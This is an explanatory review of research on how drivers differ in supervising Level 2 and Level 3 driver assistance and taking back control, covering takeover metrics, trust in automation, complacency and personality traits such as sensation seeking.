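# How drivers differ in supervising driver assistance and taking back control

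## What driver assistance asks of drivers and how their differences are measured

Driver assistance features do part of the driving. They keep the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead, and newer versions also change lanes and overtake. Most still need a person in the driver's seat, who either watches the road while the car steers or may look away but must take the wheel back when the car signals. People differ in how well they do this and how willing they are to do it. Psychologists and engineers have been measuring those differences since the early 2010s, mostly in driving simulators.

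The vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). SAE, an association of engineers, introduced the levels in 2014. The car and driver share the driving at levels 2 and 3.

### Watching the road, or taking it back

At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. DeMattia, in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, describes one such system, Mercedes-Benz's Hands-Free Highway Assist, which is due in the United States in spring 2027 and changes lanes, passes slower vehicles and takes exits at up to 85 mph. Using it hands-free still counts as driving. Under the SAE wording on a handout from PAVE (2026), a public-education campaign,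 drivers "must constantly supervise" such features.

At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself within set conditions. The driver may look away but must be "available to take over upon request", as NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, puts it. Mercedes' Drive Pilot was the first Level 3 system offered in the United States. According to WardsAuto, it worked only up to 40 mph and only in California and Nevada. In practice, the speed cap restricted it to slow traffic, where the driver could read email until the car requested a takeover.

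Partial automation tests monitoring, which means watching the road and the system closely enough to notice when the driver must act. Often no alarm will alert the driver. *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues) gives the example of a car that loses track of the lane markings without its sensors detecting the error. Safety then depends on whether the driver is watching, perhaps after an hour with nothing to do. Conditional automation lets the driver stop watching, so it tests how quickly and safely someone absorbed in an email can return to manual control. A patient driver with slow reactions might do well with partial automation but badly with conditional automation.

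Reading that email in a Level 2 car is misuse, which means using a system in ways its instructions forbid. Overreliance means depending on the system more than its abilities warrant, and a driver can do either without the other. Someone who watches the road but assumes the car will brake for a stopped truck, when it may not, overrelies on it without breaking a rule. Someone who lets go of the wheel for a minute to see what happens, ready to grab it again, is misusing the system but may judge its limits quite accurately. A camera can record misuse, but overreliance is harder to measure because the researcher has to compare what the driver expects with what the car can do.

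### One takeover, step by step

In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) tested 57 people in a fairly typical simulated takeover. The car drives itself along a two-lane highway with a speed limit of 100 km/h while the driver plays a memory game, pressing a button whenever a blue box returns to the place it occupied a set number of moves earlier. The car beeps three times and shows a text alert seven seconds before it would hit a crash scene. Those seven seconds are the time budget, which is the time between the takeover request and when the car reaches the hazard or the limit of its automation. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 195 meters in that time.

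The driver first has to notice the request to take back control. An older human-factors report from NHTSA found that requests worked best when they included something other than a visual message, which makes sense for drivers who are looking elsewhere. Trust may already matter at this stage, since a driver convinced that the car can cope might not take the alert seriously. Next, the driver has to look up from any other activity, such as a game, and back at the road. People who switch attention easily should do this faster, and so should people who had kept glancing up. The driver then has to move their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals. That depends on agility, but also on whether they had chosen to pick up something that they must now put down.

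Then the driver has to understand the scene, which means recognizing that the lane is blocked, judging how fast the gap is closing, and checking for a car coming up in the next lane. The driver has to hold all of this in working memory, the capacity to hold and process information over a few seconds. Bolder and more cautious drivers may differ in whether they brake or change lanes, and how sharply. Practice at handling a car should help with the maneuver itself, during which the driver keeps checking and correcting the result.

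On a real road, the steps of a takeover overlap. McDonald and colleagues describe physical, visual and cognitive processes that all start at the signal, any of which can be the slowest. For example, a driver who is eating may know exactly what to do before finding somewhere to put the food. This makes the effect of a trait hard to detect, because the trait changes takeover time only if it affects the slowest process. Moving the hands quickly saves no time if the driver is still working out what lies ahead. A trait could therefore affect takeover time in one experiment but not in another, even if both experiments are sound.

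Takeover time runs from the request (or from the triggering event, if there is no request) to the driver's first deliberate steering or pedal input. Experimenters set their own thresholds for what counts as deliberate. In *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 71 papers on Level 3 takeovers and found steering thresholds ranging from 0.25 to 10 degrees. The most common rule was 2 degrees of steering or 10 percent of brake-pedal travel. Thirty of the papers timed when the driver switched off the automation, which is a different measure. Differences of a few tenths of a second between studies' averages therefore mean very little.

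Takeover quality is how safely the driver handles the car after taking control. Cao and colleagues found that the most common measures were how much the car wanders within its lane (19 papers) and the minimum time to collision (17 papers). Time to collision is the gap to the obstacle divided by the closing speed, so 20 meters at 10 meters per second leaves two seconds. Only seven papers counted actual collisions. Liang and colleagues point out that a fast takeover isn't necessarily safe, since a driver who brakes hard at the first beep responds quickly but may be hit from behind.

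Variation between drivers also makes the time budget hard to set. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a Delft thesis that reviews 100 articles on the problem, describes how a budget that is too short is unsafe and uncomfortable, while one that is too long lets drivers' alertness drop.

### Traits and states, skill and style

A 2014 review from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) examined which differences between people might matter once cars began to drive themselves part of the time. Research on takeovers in cars had barely started, so the review drew on other fields, where people working with automation differed considerably in how well they could monitor it and how much they trusted it. It grouped the differences into dispositions, stable traits, the operator's current state, attitudes and demographics, and identified valid tests and questionnaires where they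 existed. It also inferred from the literature which groups of drivers were likely to be at risk, which later experiments would need to check.

Drivers differ in traits, which stay fairly stable over months or years, and in states, such as tiredness, which pass. The distinction matters for design because a carmaker could in principle adjust a system once to suit a trait, but the system would have to monitor a state minute by minute. Summarizing earlier work, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) note in *When Context Dominates* that fixed characteristics such as driving experience may explain little of how fast people take over, while heart rate, gaze and the driver's own sense of having capacity to spare are useful predictors. This is some evidence that traits are weaker predictors, but the comparison somewhat favors states, because researchers measure a state close to the takeover it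 is supposed to predict and may have measured the trait only once, on a form. Traits can also affect takeovers through states, since a person who bores easily will more often be bored.

Liang and colleagues used a questionnaire that measures both skill (what a driver can do) and style (what a driver chooses to do). The skill questions cover years and distance driven, how often the person drives, and how well they think they drive and take over. The style questions cover attitude to risk, trust in the system, how often the person uses driver assistance, and four ways of taking over: reckless, anxious, angry and patient. Skill and style are not independent, because experience affects both. Shah et al. list experience, personality and risk tolerance among the sources of driving style. One weakness of the skill measure is that it relies partly on drivers' opinions of their own ability.

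Laboratory studies are better at showing drivers' skill than at showing what they choose to do. Participants in the Delft simulator were told to take over immediately, and most people in an experiment follow instructions, but nobody gives drivers that instruction in everyday driving.

### How a difference between people shows up in the data

The simplest method is to compare two groups. Suppose, with invented figures, that drivers who trust automation take over in 2.8 seconds on average and wary drivers in 2.5, and that individuals typically fall within a second or so of their group's average. Even if the difference is real, a randomly chosen trusting driver will be slower than a randomly chosen wary one only about 58% of the time. Groups also differ in ways other than the one being compared. Older drivers, for example, have usually driven for longer, so a comparison by age is partly a comparison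 by experience.

When the trait is a score on a scale, researchers usually report a correlation, written r. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other, which is 4 percent for r = 0.2 and 25 percent for r = 0.5. If a trait has nothing to do with takeover time, about 50 of every 100 drivers who score above the median on it will also be slower than the median driver to take over. With r = 0.2 the number is about 56, and with r = 0.5 about 67 (assuming scores follow a bell curve). So a correlation of 0.2 can matter to a regulator considering a million cars, but it is almost useless for predicting whether a particular buyer will be dangerous. A correlation of either size does not establish that the trait causes the behavior.

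Small samples make differences between drivers much harder to measure. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Small-Scale Simulation Study in California Analyzed Driver Performance, Posture, and Eye Movement* (2026) describes an experiment with 12 participants, all in their twenties. Twelve people may be enough to compare several levels of automation if each person tries them all, but they are far too few to measure how drivers' traits relate to their behavior. If the true correlation is 0.2, the correlation measured in a sample of 12 will fall between about −0.4 and 0.7 in 19 cases out of 20. It must reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so a study of this size that reports a significant link has almost certainly exaggerated it. Detecting a true correlation of 0.2 four times out of five takes roughly 190 people.

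Few simulator studies come near that. Liang and colleagues analyzed 466 takeovers by 57 people, and for questions about traits, the number of people is what matters. They also recruited only people who could drive without glasses, which probably reduced the share of older drivers.

Noise has the opposite effect and hides links that exist. A driver's performance in a single takeover depends a good deal on luck, such as where they were looking when the beep came. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 (where 1 would mean perfectly repeatable scores) and a single takeover only 0.4, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as about 0.28. Measuring several takeovers per driver reduces this problem, even without adding more drivers.

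### Level 3 in the laboratory, Level 2 on the road

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). In *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* (2021), de Winter, Stanton and Eisma criticized that collection. About 96 percent of the studies used a simulator, and 93 percent of the takeover times followed a request, so the standard experiment simulates conditional automation.

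Azimi and colleagues note that most cars on the road still need a human to oversee them. Recent product decisions have mostly kept that requirement. Mercedes has replaced Drive Pilot with a Level 2 system in the facelifted S-Class. heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* attributes this to low demand for a system that worked only up to 95 km/h and could hand back control at a few seconds' notice. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW is leaving its Level 3 system out of the facelifted 7 Series, also because of low demand. By contrast, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026) describes General Motors' plans for an eyes-off system across much of its range.

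De Winter and colleagues doubt that the usual experiment is realistic even for Level 3. To give seven seconds' notice at 120 km/h, a car must reliably detect an obstacle 233 meters away, and a car that can do that should be able to brake by itself. The human safety driver acted first in three-quarters of nearly 160,000 recorded occasions when test vehicles left automated mode. In crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, the car missed the hazard and gave no takeover request.

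The experiments are still relevant to Level 2, because a driver who has noticed a hazard unaided must also understand it, decide what to do and steer. Results on reaction speed or working memory may well carry over, but results on traits that affect what drivers are willing to do are less likely to. Half of the sessions for which de Winter and colleagues had figures involved 36 minutes of driving or less, often with several takeovers. That is hardly long enough for drivers to get bored, let alone develop the habits of someone who has owned the car for a year. A simulator study that finds no effect of a taste for risk, for example, is therefore weak evidence about how people who like risk behave in their own Level 2 cars.

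## General trust in automation and the tendency to check it too little

Some people leave a machine to do its job, while others keep checking it. If these habits carry over to cars, a driver who trusts machines in general should watch a Level 2 car less closely than a wary driver does, and take longer to notice when it goes wrong. Human-factors researchers mostly use Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Because trust is an attitude rather than a behavior, a driver can trust the car completely and still watch the road, out of habit or because the car sounds a warning whenever they look away.

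### Three layers of trust

Hoff and Bashir reviewed 127 studies of people working with automated systems and divided trust into three layers. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) applies these layers to cars. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust automation before encountering a particular system. It is fairly stable and varies with age, gender, personality and culture. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as how hard the task is, how well the system is performing and how confident the driver feels about driving unaided. Learned trust comes from knowledge and experience. Some of it forms before the first drive, from the brand's reputation or a friend's car, and the rest builds up during use.

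Dispositional trust delays a takeover only if it raises the driver's trust in the particular car, that trust leads the driver to look at the road less, and looking less makes the driver slower to step in. If each of these links had a correlation of 0.5 in the expected direction (an invented figure), and disposition affected delay in no other way, the correlation between disposition and delay would be the product of the three, or about 0.125. Disposition would then explain less than 2 percent of the variation in delay, and a study would need about 500 drivers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the correlation. No simulator study is that large, so researchers have tested the links separately.

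### Questionnaires given before the drive

Researchers usually measure dispositional trust with a short questionnaire. *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023) used six statements about self-driving vehicles, adapted from a scale by the psychologist Stephanie Merritt about machines in general. Respondents rate how much they agree, for example, that they trust self-driving vehicles until they have a reason not to, or that on the whole they distrust them.

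Complacency potential is a person's tendency, measured by questionnaire, to check automation too little. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published the first scale, the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, in 1993. Its statements are mostly about whether machines can be relied on. Respondents rate, for example, whether automatic landing systems have made flying safer, and whether they would rather deposit money at a cash machine than with a bank teller. Some statements mention video recorders and library card catalogs. People fill in questionnaires on general trust and complacency potential before they have used the system. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* points out that the questionnaires therefore leave out any trust people learn later.

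The AICP-R, a revision published in 2019, has ten statements about automation in general. Five are about using automation to ease a heavy workload, and five are about monitoring it, such as whether constantly watching an automated system is a waste of time. Its developers gave all these scales to 475 people online. They also asked participants to imagine being very busy and estimate how often they would check the automation in several situations, including riding in a self-driving car and flying a full passenger jet on autopilot.

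| Scale | Internal consistency (alpha) | Correlation with intended checking |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust machines | 0.89 | −0.15 |
| 1993 complacency scale | 0.74 | −0.08 |
| 2019 revision, easing workload | 0.84 | −0.07 |
| 2019 revision, monitoring | 0.77 | −0.38 |

Alpha measures how well the answers to a scale's statements agree with one another, with 1 as the maximum. A high alpha doesn't show that people would give the same answers a year later, as they should if the scale measures a trait. Another problem with the 1993 scale is that three of the four parts its developers defined had alphas below 0.4 in the new sample, although the researchers could obtain only 12 of the original 16 statements.

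The monitoring statements predicted intended checking best, partly because they measure nearly the same thing. Someone who has just agreed that watching automation wastes time is unlikely to say a few minutes later that they would watch it constantly. The weak result for general trust is more informative. Propensity to trust correlated only 0.16 with the monitoring statements, so many people who readily trust machines still think they should monitor them. A questionnaire on general trust may therefore miss the drivers who watch too little.

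### Trust and where drivers look

Eye trackers let researchers measure attention without asking drivers to report it. In *Keep Your Scanners Peeled* (2016), Hergeth and colleagues tracked the gaze of 35 people in a driving simulator as they did a visually demanding task while the car drove itself. Drivers who reported more trust checked the automation less often, and those whose trust rose during the session checked it less as time went on. According to Ayoub and colleagues, the relation held for dispositional, situational and learned trust. *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity* also measured the skin's electrical activity, which rises when a person is tense or alert. The more the participants trusted the car, the less they watched the road and the lower this activity was.

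These correlations don't show whether trust affects behavior or the reverse. A driver who has been absorbed in a game for ten minutes without incident may conclude that the car is trustworthy. Testing whether trust affects behavior requires an experiment that changes drivers' trust and then measures what they do.

Researchers at TUM put 40 people through a 17-minute simulated highway drive at Level 3. Half received an introduction designed to raise their trust in the car, and half received one designed to lower it. The first group looked less at the road and the instruments and more at a side task. When drivers had to intervene to avoid hitting an obstacle, the first group took over more than a second later on average than the second. Six people in the first group hit the obstacle, and nobody in the second did. This is the best evidence that trust can delay a takeover. However, the introductions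 may also have changed what people knew about the car's limits, and people who know that a car can miss obstacles have a reason to watch the road however much they trust it.

The content of a briefing doesn't always affect how much drivers trust automation. In an experiment at the Japan Automobile Research Institute, 55 people who had never used Level 2 automation received a five-minute briefing on either the bare minimum, how the system worked, or its limits. Trust rose from about 54 to 68 on a 100-point scale over the session, with no detectable difference between the briefings. The drivers whose trust grew most also reported more mind-wandering. But in takeovers, people who had learned how the system worked reacted faster than those who had learned about its limits. Trust was similar in these two groups, so something else must explain the difference, probably what they had learned to look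 for.

### When the car fails without warning

In two further studies at TUM, 45 people drove the same simulated city route five times over about two weeks, using a Level 2 system that let them take their hands off the wheel. The system worked perfectly for 22 people, but for the other 23 it reached its limits five times per drive and gave them four seconds' notice to take over. Near the end of the fifth drive, the car headed for a construction barrier without slowing down or giving a warning. It also failed to respond to a speed-limit sign, after which a driver traveling at the usual 30 km/h had almost six seconds to react.

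| | System had worked perfectly | System had reached its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Intervened only after the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

The drivers who had experienced the limits trusted the system less and reacted sooner. This fits the idea that trust delays intervention, but they had also practiced about 25 takeovers, which alone might have made them react sooner. The two studies also took place months apart, so drivers were not randomly assigned to the groups.

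Trust made no detectable difference to how much these drivers looked away. Both groups looked away from the road about 20 percent of the time on every drive, perhaps because the car warned them after five seconds of looking away. Such warnings can weaken the link between trust and gaze without making every driver attentive enough to stop at a barrier.

### Trust before use and trust during it

Ayoub and colleagues examined what happens when drivers' expectations don't match how the car performs. They showed 42 students videos of a simulated Level 3 car in awkward situations, such as coming up behind a broken-down truck. Half of the students first watched ten videos in which the car coped, which was meant to make them trust it too much. The other half watched ten in which it failed. Everyone then watched 20 more videos, in which the car failed one, four or six times (95, 80 or 70 percent accuracy).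 Each student completed all three accuracy levels, on separate days.

After each of the 20 videos, the students rated their trust on a six-question scale. Holthausen introduced the scale in *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* because general questionnaires overlook how trust varies with the situation. Ratings adjusted quickly. Among students who had watched ten failures, average trust rose from about 1.8 out of 7 to 3.9 after one video of the 95-percent car. Across the 20 videos, trust followed the car's accuracy. The students' starting point made no significant difference to the overall score, but it did affect their answers to the most direct question, whether they trusted the automation in this situation.

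Their decisions looked different. Each video paused before the outcome so that students could choose whether to take over, and they could change their answer after seeing what the car did. Those who had started with ten successes agreed with the car more often and changed their minds less, and the car's accuracy had no significant effect on either measure. People may revise their opinion of a car long before they revise their behavior, but that is hard to conclude from these results because the measure of agreement mixes trust with skill at spotting trouble. It counts how often a student correctly predicted whether the car would cope, so a student who never took over would have scored 95, 80 and 70 percent at the three levels of accuracy. The failures also happened only in bad weather, which gave the students a clue that had nothing to do with trust. In addition, ten videos create an expectation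 about one car, which is learned trust and much more fleeting than a disposition.

Avetisyan and colleagues measured 70 students' disposition directly, then had them rate their trust every 25 seconds while using a simulated Level 3 car. For some students, all eight takeover requests were justified; for others, four of the eight were false alarms; and for others still, the car missed four hazards. A clustering program then grouped students who gave similar answers on 48 measures, including trust, personality and emotions.

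| Group | Students | Dispositional trust (0 to 1) | Trust during the drive (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believers | 31 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Oscillators | 23 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Disbelievers | 16 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Oscillators had the highest trust beforehand, but their trust rose and fell with what the car had just done. Believers started with moderate trust, which grew. A questionnaire filled in at the dealership would have wrongly identified the oscillators as the drivers likely to trust the car most. It would have been more accurate for the disbelievers, who were wary at the start and mostly stayed that way.

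The groups may not be natural types, because a clustering program divides people up whether or not such types exist. A second program could assign students to the right group about 90 percent of the time, but it used the same measures that had created the groups. The most useful single measure was the version of the car a student had driven, which alone gave the right group for 60 percent of them. Some oscillators may have been trusting people who happened to get an unreliable car. The groups also describe only feelings and attitudes, so they don't show that believers looked at the road less or took over later.

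### What Level 2 users report

Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, surveyed people who use these cars, unlike studies that put students who haven't chosen to buy the system in a simulator. They recruited at Tesla charging stations in the Netherlands, in owners' clubs and online forums, and among Toyota's European staff. Of the 1,137 people whose answers they kept, about 640 answered the questions on trust and monitoring. Almost nine in ten trusted the car to keep its speed and distance, and about the same proportion reported monitoring its performance most of the time. Only 22 percent agreed that they did other things while it drove.

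The researchers had expected the monitoring question to work as a measure of trust, but they left it out because the answers didn't fit closely enough with those to the other trust questions. The fit should have been closer if people who trusted the car more watched it less. Trust correlated 0.37 with how often people used the automation and only 0.21 with doing other things at the wheel. The link with use shrank once the researchers accounted for how comfortable and enjoyable people found the system. *Which partially automated driving function do drivers prefer?* reports two field studies on public highways that also connect trust with use. The 132 drivers generally came to trust their Level 2 cars more over time, and their trust was reflected in how much they used the automation.

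Surveys like this probably make drivers look more attentive than they are. People know they are supposed to watch the road, and keen club members may want to defend the technology (although owners also describe overtrust in interviews). Even among these respondents, only 62 percent said they always monitored the road with the automation on, compared with 79 percent when driving manually.

### Is checking less a mistake?

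Some psychologists have objected to the word "complacency" because it implies that the driver is at fault. Attention is limited, and watching a machine that hardly ever fails leaves less of it for other things. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people were worst at noticing failures when the automation was consistently reliable, but only if they had other tasks to do at the same time. This looks more like a sensible way to divide attention than laziness. In a later review, Parasuraman and Manzey accepted that such a strategy may be rational when the automation is very reliable.

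A driver can miss a failure without being complacent. Suppose a hazard is visible for three seconds before it is too late to act, and a driver glances up briefly every four seconds. The driver will miss one hazard in four on average, even if glancing that often is the best possible compromise between watching the road and attending to everything else.

The usual reply is to judge people by how often they check, compared with the best rate for the task, not by whether they missed something. By this standard, some operators do check too little. Eye-tracking studies found that people who missed automation failures had looked at the automated part of the display less than those who caught them. Checking too little is also harder to defend at Level 2, because the driver has agreed to watch throughout and other road users bear part of the risk.

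Drivers also can't easily tell how reliable their car is. If a car has covered some distance without a dangerous failure, the highest failure rate consistent with that record, at 95 percent confidence, is about three divided by the distance. A driver who has covered 9,000 km without a dangerous failure can rule out only rates above about one per 3,000 km, which for many people would mean several a year. Even a rational driver would need a great deal of experience before deciding that it was safe to look away. The case for looking away is much stronger at Level 3, where the carmaker has committed to alerting the driver when they need to take over.

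### Does disposition still matter once a driver knows the car?

Experience has a large effect on trust. Walker, Forster and colleagues conclude in *Trust in automated vehicles* that experience plays a vital role in calibration, which means bringing trust into line with what the car can do. A British evidence review, *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, found that trust varied with the type of technology, its reliability and the driving conditions. In Ayoub and colleagues' experiment, the students' trust ratings changed within a few videos. On this evidence, a driver's general readiness to trust should matter most in the first hours with a new car and less as the driver gets to know it.

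Experience corrects trust only if it includes failures that the driver notices. A trusting driver whose car works well for months has little reason to become more careful, and a driver who is looking at a phone may not see the car drift toward the next lane and recover. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* reports that Level 2 users became more comfortable not watching closely as they gained experience, and that their cars issued more warnings.

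A driver's general trust in machines could also have a lasting effect by influencing whether they use the system. A person who distrusts machines may never buy it or may switch it off after a week, while a trusting person may use it daily. If so, trusting drivers would drive more of the kilometers covered with automation and encounter more of its failures, even if they watched the road as well as wary drivers. Studies that tell every participant to switch the automation on can't detect this effect.

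To settle the question, researchers would need to measure people's disposition to trust automation before they get the car, record their glances and trust months later, and check whether disposition still predicts glances among people with the same current trust. Hergeth and colleagues' finding that dispositional trust is associated with less monitoring comes from a single session. In the two-week TUM studies, researchers measured propensity to trust with a questionnaire but used the scores only to describe the sample.

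## Sensation seeking and other personality traits

Watching a car steer itself for an hour is tedious, and some people tolerate tedium much worse than others. Out of boredom, even a driver who doesn't trust a Level 2 car very much can stop watching it. This makes sensation seeking, the pursuit of new and intense experiences and a willingness to take risks for them, an obvious trait to study.

The psychologist Marvin Zuckerman's questionnaire divides sensation seeking into four parts: a taste for thrills and adventure, a taste for unfamiliar experiences such as new foods and places, disinhibition (such as wild parties and drinking), and susceptibility to boredom. Jeffrey Arnett defined the trait as a need for novel and intense stimulation, leaving out risk, and his 20-statement questionnaire from 1994 covers only novelty and intensity. Studies that use different questionnaires may therefore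 measure somewhat different things.

### Speeding and crashes in ordinary cars

*Personal Factors*, Goldenbeld and van Schagen's summary for a European road-safety database, found fairly consistent evidence that sensation seekers report more speeding, risky overtaking, drunk driving and crashes. The link remains after researchers account for demographics and other personality traits, but the independent effect of sensation seeking is small, and nearly all of the surveys may exaggerate it.

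Louw, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues measured speed directly in *The Relationship Between Sensation Seeking and Speed Choice in Road Environments*. They asked 35 people to drive a simulator as if in a hurry, and scores on Arnett's sensation-seeking questionnaire correlated 0.63 with drivers' maximum speed. The correlation was above 0.8 among drivers under 25 and among those aged 25 to 40, but those groups had only 8 and 12 members, so the true figures are probably lower. The link was weaker on roads with more hazards. In an online study of 121 people who watched videos of a junction, sensation seekers also accepted smaller gaps in traffic when turning.

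### Picking up the phone or taking the wheel

Driver assistance takes away much of what sensation seekers might enjoy about driving. One prediction is that they will look for stimulation elsewhere, probably on a phone, and so misuse the system. Another is that they will avoid the system because they would rather drive. The first prediction is based on susceptibility to boredom and the second on thrill seeking, which are both parts of Zuckerman's trait. Both could be true of the same person, who might text in a traffic jam but switch the automation off on a mountain road.

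Rudin-Brown and Parker's 2004 experiment is the best evidence for misuse. They tested adaptive cruise control, which controls speed and following distance but, unlike a Level 2 system, does not steer. Eighteen experienced drivers followed another vehicle on a test track under three conditions, in varying order. In one, they kept their own distance, which averaged two seconds (about 56 meters at 100 km/h). In the other two, the cruise control kept a gap of 1.4 seconds (about 39 meters) or 2.4 seconds (about 67 meters).

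The drivers also had to locate items as a secondary task and complete a timed hazard-detection task. With cruise control on, they located significantly more items per minute but responded to hazards more slowly. Their position in the lane also varied more, although they still had to steer. These changes were all greater in drivers who scored high on sensation seeking. During the 2.4-second condition, the researchers simulated a failure of the cruise control. Trust rose once people had used the system, and the failure didn't reduce it.

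This fits the idea that sensation seekers put the attention they save into something else. But the experimenters supplied the secondary task, so participants didn't have to decide to break a rule, as drivers do when they pick up a phone. The sample was also small. Eighteen people can be enough to show the effect of cruise control, which every driver tried, but they are too few to estimate the effect of a personality trait reliably, so the effect of sensation seeking is probably smaller than it looked.

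In *Use Patterns Among Early Adopters of Adaptive Cruise Control*, Xiong, Boyle and colleagues (2012) observed 24 users of these systems in a simulator and sorted them into risky, moderately risky and conservative groups. The risky drivers responded later to critical events, and their cars issued more warnings. The difference in warnings is expected because the researchers used the number of warnings to form the groups. The slower responses are more informative, but the groups reflect how people used the system, and sensation seeking is only one possible reason for risky use.

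In a German simulator experiment, 46 drivers used an automated car that followed a slow vehicle along a two-lane country road and didn't overtake because of fog. Drivers could switch off the automation and overtake, which was dangerous. Those who scored high on sensation seeking or impulsivity switched it off sooner, and none of three kinds of feedback from the car made a difference. The experiment measured takeovers that the car hadn't prompted, in a situation where waiting was the right choice.

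The two experiments suggest that sensation seekers do whatever is most stimulating at the time, either a side task or a risky maneuver. This explanation is plausible, but it could fit almost any result unless researchers predict in advance which activity people will choose. The experiments also can't show whether sensation seekers would buy the automation or use it every day.

Interest in misuse also extends well beyond thrill-seekers. Payre and colleagues surveyed 421 French drivers for *Intention to use a fully automated car*, and almost 71 percent said they would be interested in using such a car while impaired, by alcohol for example. That could be sensible in a car that never needed a driver, but it would be dangerous in a Level 2 car. Attitudes predicted intention to use full automation better than driving-related sensation seeking did.

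### Control

Locus of control is how much people believe they control what happens to them. People with an internal locus think a careful driver can prevent accidents, while people with an external locus attribute accidents more to luck or other drivers. When the cruise control failed in Rudin-Brown and Parker's experiment, drivers with an external locus intervened more slowly. This makes sense, because someone who thinks crashes are mostly bad luck has less reason to watch for one. Few other personality results come from a failure in a real car, but this one rests on 18 drivers and a single failure. Louw and colleagues gave their drivers a questionnaire on locus of control in traffic and found no consistent relation with speed. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because speed is a different outcome.

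Desire for control is how much people like to make decisions for themselves. In an Israeli online survey of 447 people, those with a low desire for control and those with an external locus of control were more accepting of fully self-driving cars. If the same is true of Level 2 systems, the people most willing to let the car drive would include those who are slowest to take back control.

The Israeli researchers also concluded that sensation seekers are less accepting of self-driving cars because they have an external locus of control and a low desire for control. This explanation contradicts the survey's own results, in which both traits were associated with greater acceptance. The survey is therefore poor evidence that sensation seekers avoid automation.

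Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2025) interviewed drivers of Level 2 cars for *Disuse of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS)*, asking why they avoid the systems or switch them off. A sense of control was one of nine themes. Some people may therefore want control so strongly that they don't use the systems and never have to supervise them.

### The Big Five

Most personality research outside traffic psychology uses the Big Five traits: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (organization and reliability), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (trust and cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency to get nervous or upset easily). Three studies cover the stages from wanting a driver assistance system to taking back control from it.

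Nordhoff and Lehtonen (2025), in *Examining the effect of personality on user acceptance of conditionally automated vehicles*, surveyed 9,339 car drivers in nine countries about whether they intended to use a Level 3 car.

In *The Effects of Type of Road and Driver Personality*, Halama, Thüring and Brandenburg (2023) had 38 people drive a Tesla Model S with Autopilot around a 24-kilometer route north of Berlin, on rural roads and motorways. None had used a Level 2 system before. The drivers could switch on cruise control alone, add automatic steering or drive manually, and experimenters noted their choice in six stretches of about two minutes each.

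Li, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Personality Openness Predicts Driver Trust in Automated Driving*, tested 28 students in a simulated Level 2 car. The students added numbers on a tablet for about 40 minutes while the car drove through a city. Roughly every two minutes there was an emergency, such as pedestrians crossing or a car ahead braking sharply, and the students had to decide for themselves when to take over. The car would have crashed in at most two of the 24 emergencies, and each crash would have cost the student a tenth of the maximum payment.

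| Trait | Intention to use Level 3 | Use of Autopilot | How often drivers checked the road | How early drivers took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.19 | −0.05 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.03 | −0.17 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Extraversion | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.27 | −0.01 |
| Agreeableness | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Neuroticism | 0.02 | −0.40 | −0.10 | 0.01 |

The first column of correlations comes from Nordhoff and Lehtonen, the next from Halama and colleagues, and the last two from Li and colleagues. Even the largest correlations with intention account for less than 4 percent of its variation. After Nordhoff and Lehtonen controlled for trust, social influence and other attitudes, every effect of personality on intention was below 0.10. They concluded that designing cars around customers' personalities may do little to increase trust and acceptance.

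In the Tesla study, drivers used steering and speed control together in 76 percent of the motorway stretches and 63 percent of the rural ones. Neuroticism was the only Big Five trait significantly related to use, and more nervous drivers used the automation less. Given the sample, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.64 to −0.09. Drivers filled in the personality questionnaire after the drive, so an uncomfortable hour in an unfamiliar car may have led some to rate themselves as more nervous. Halama and colleagues point out that almost everyone used the automation a lot, perhaps because the chance to drive a Tesla attracted people keen to try it. That left little variation in use for any trait to explain. Two experimenters sat in the car throughout, which would discourage most people from misusing the automation.

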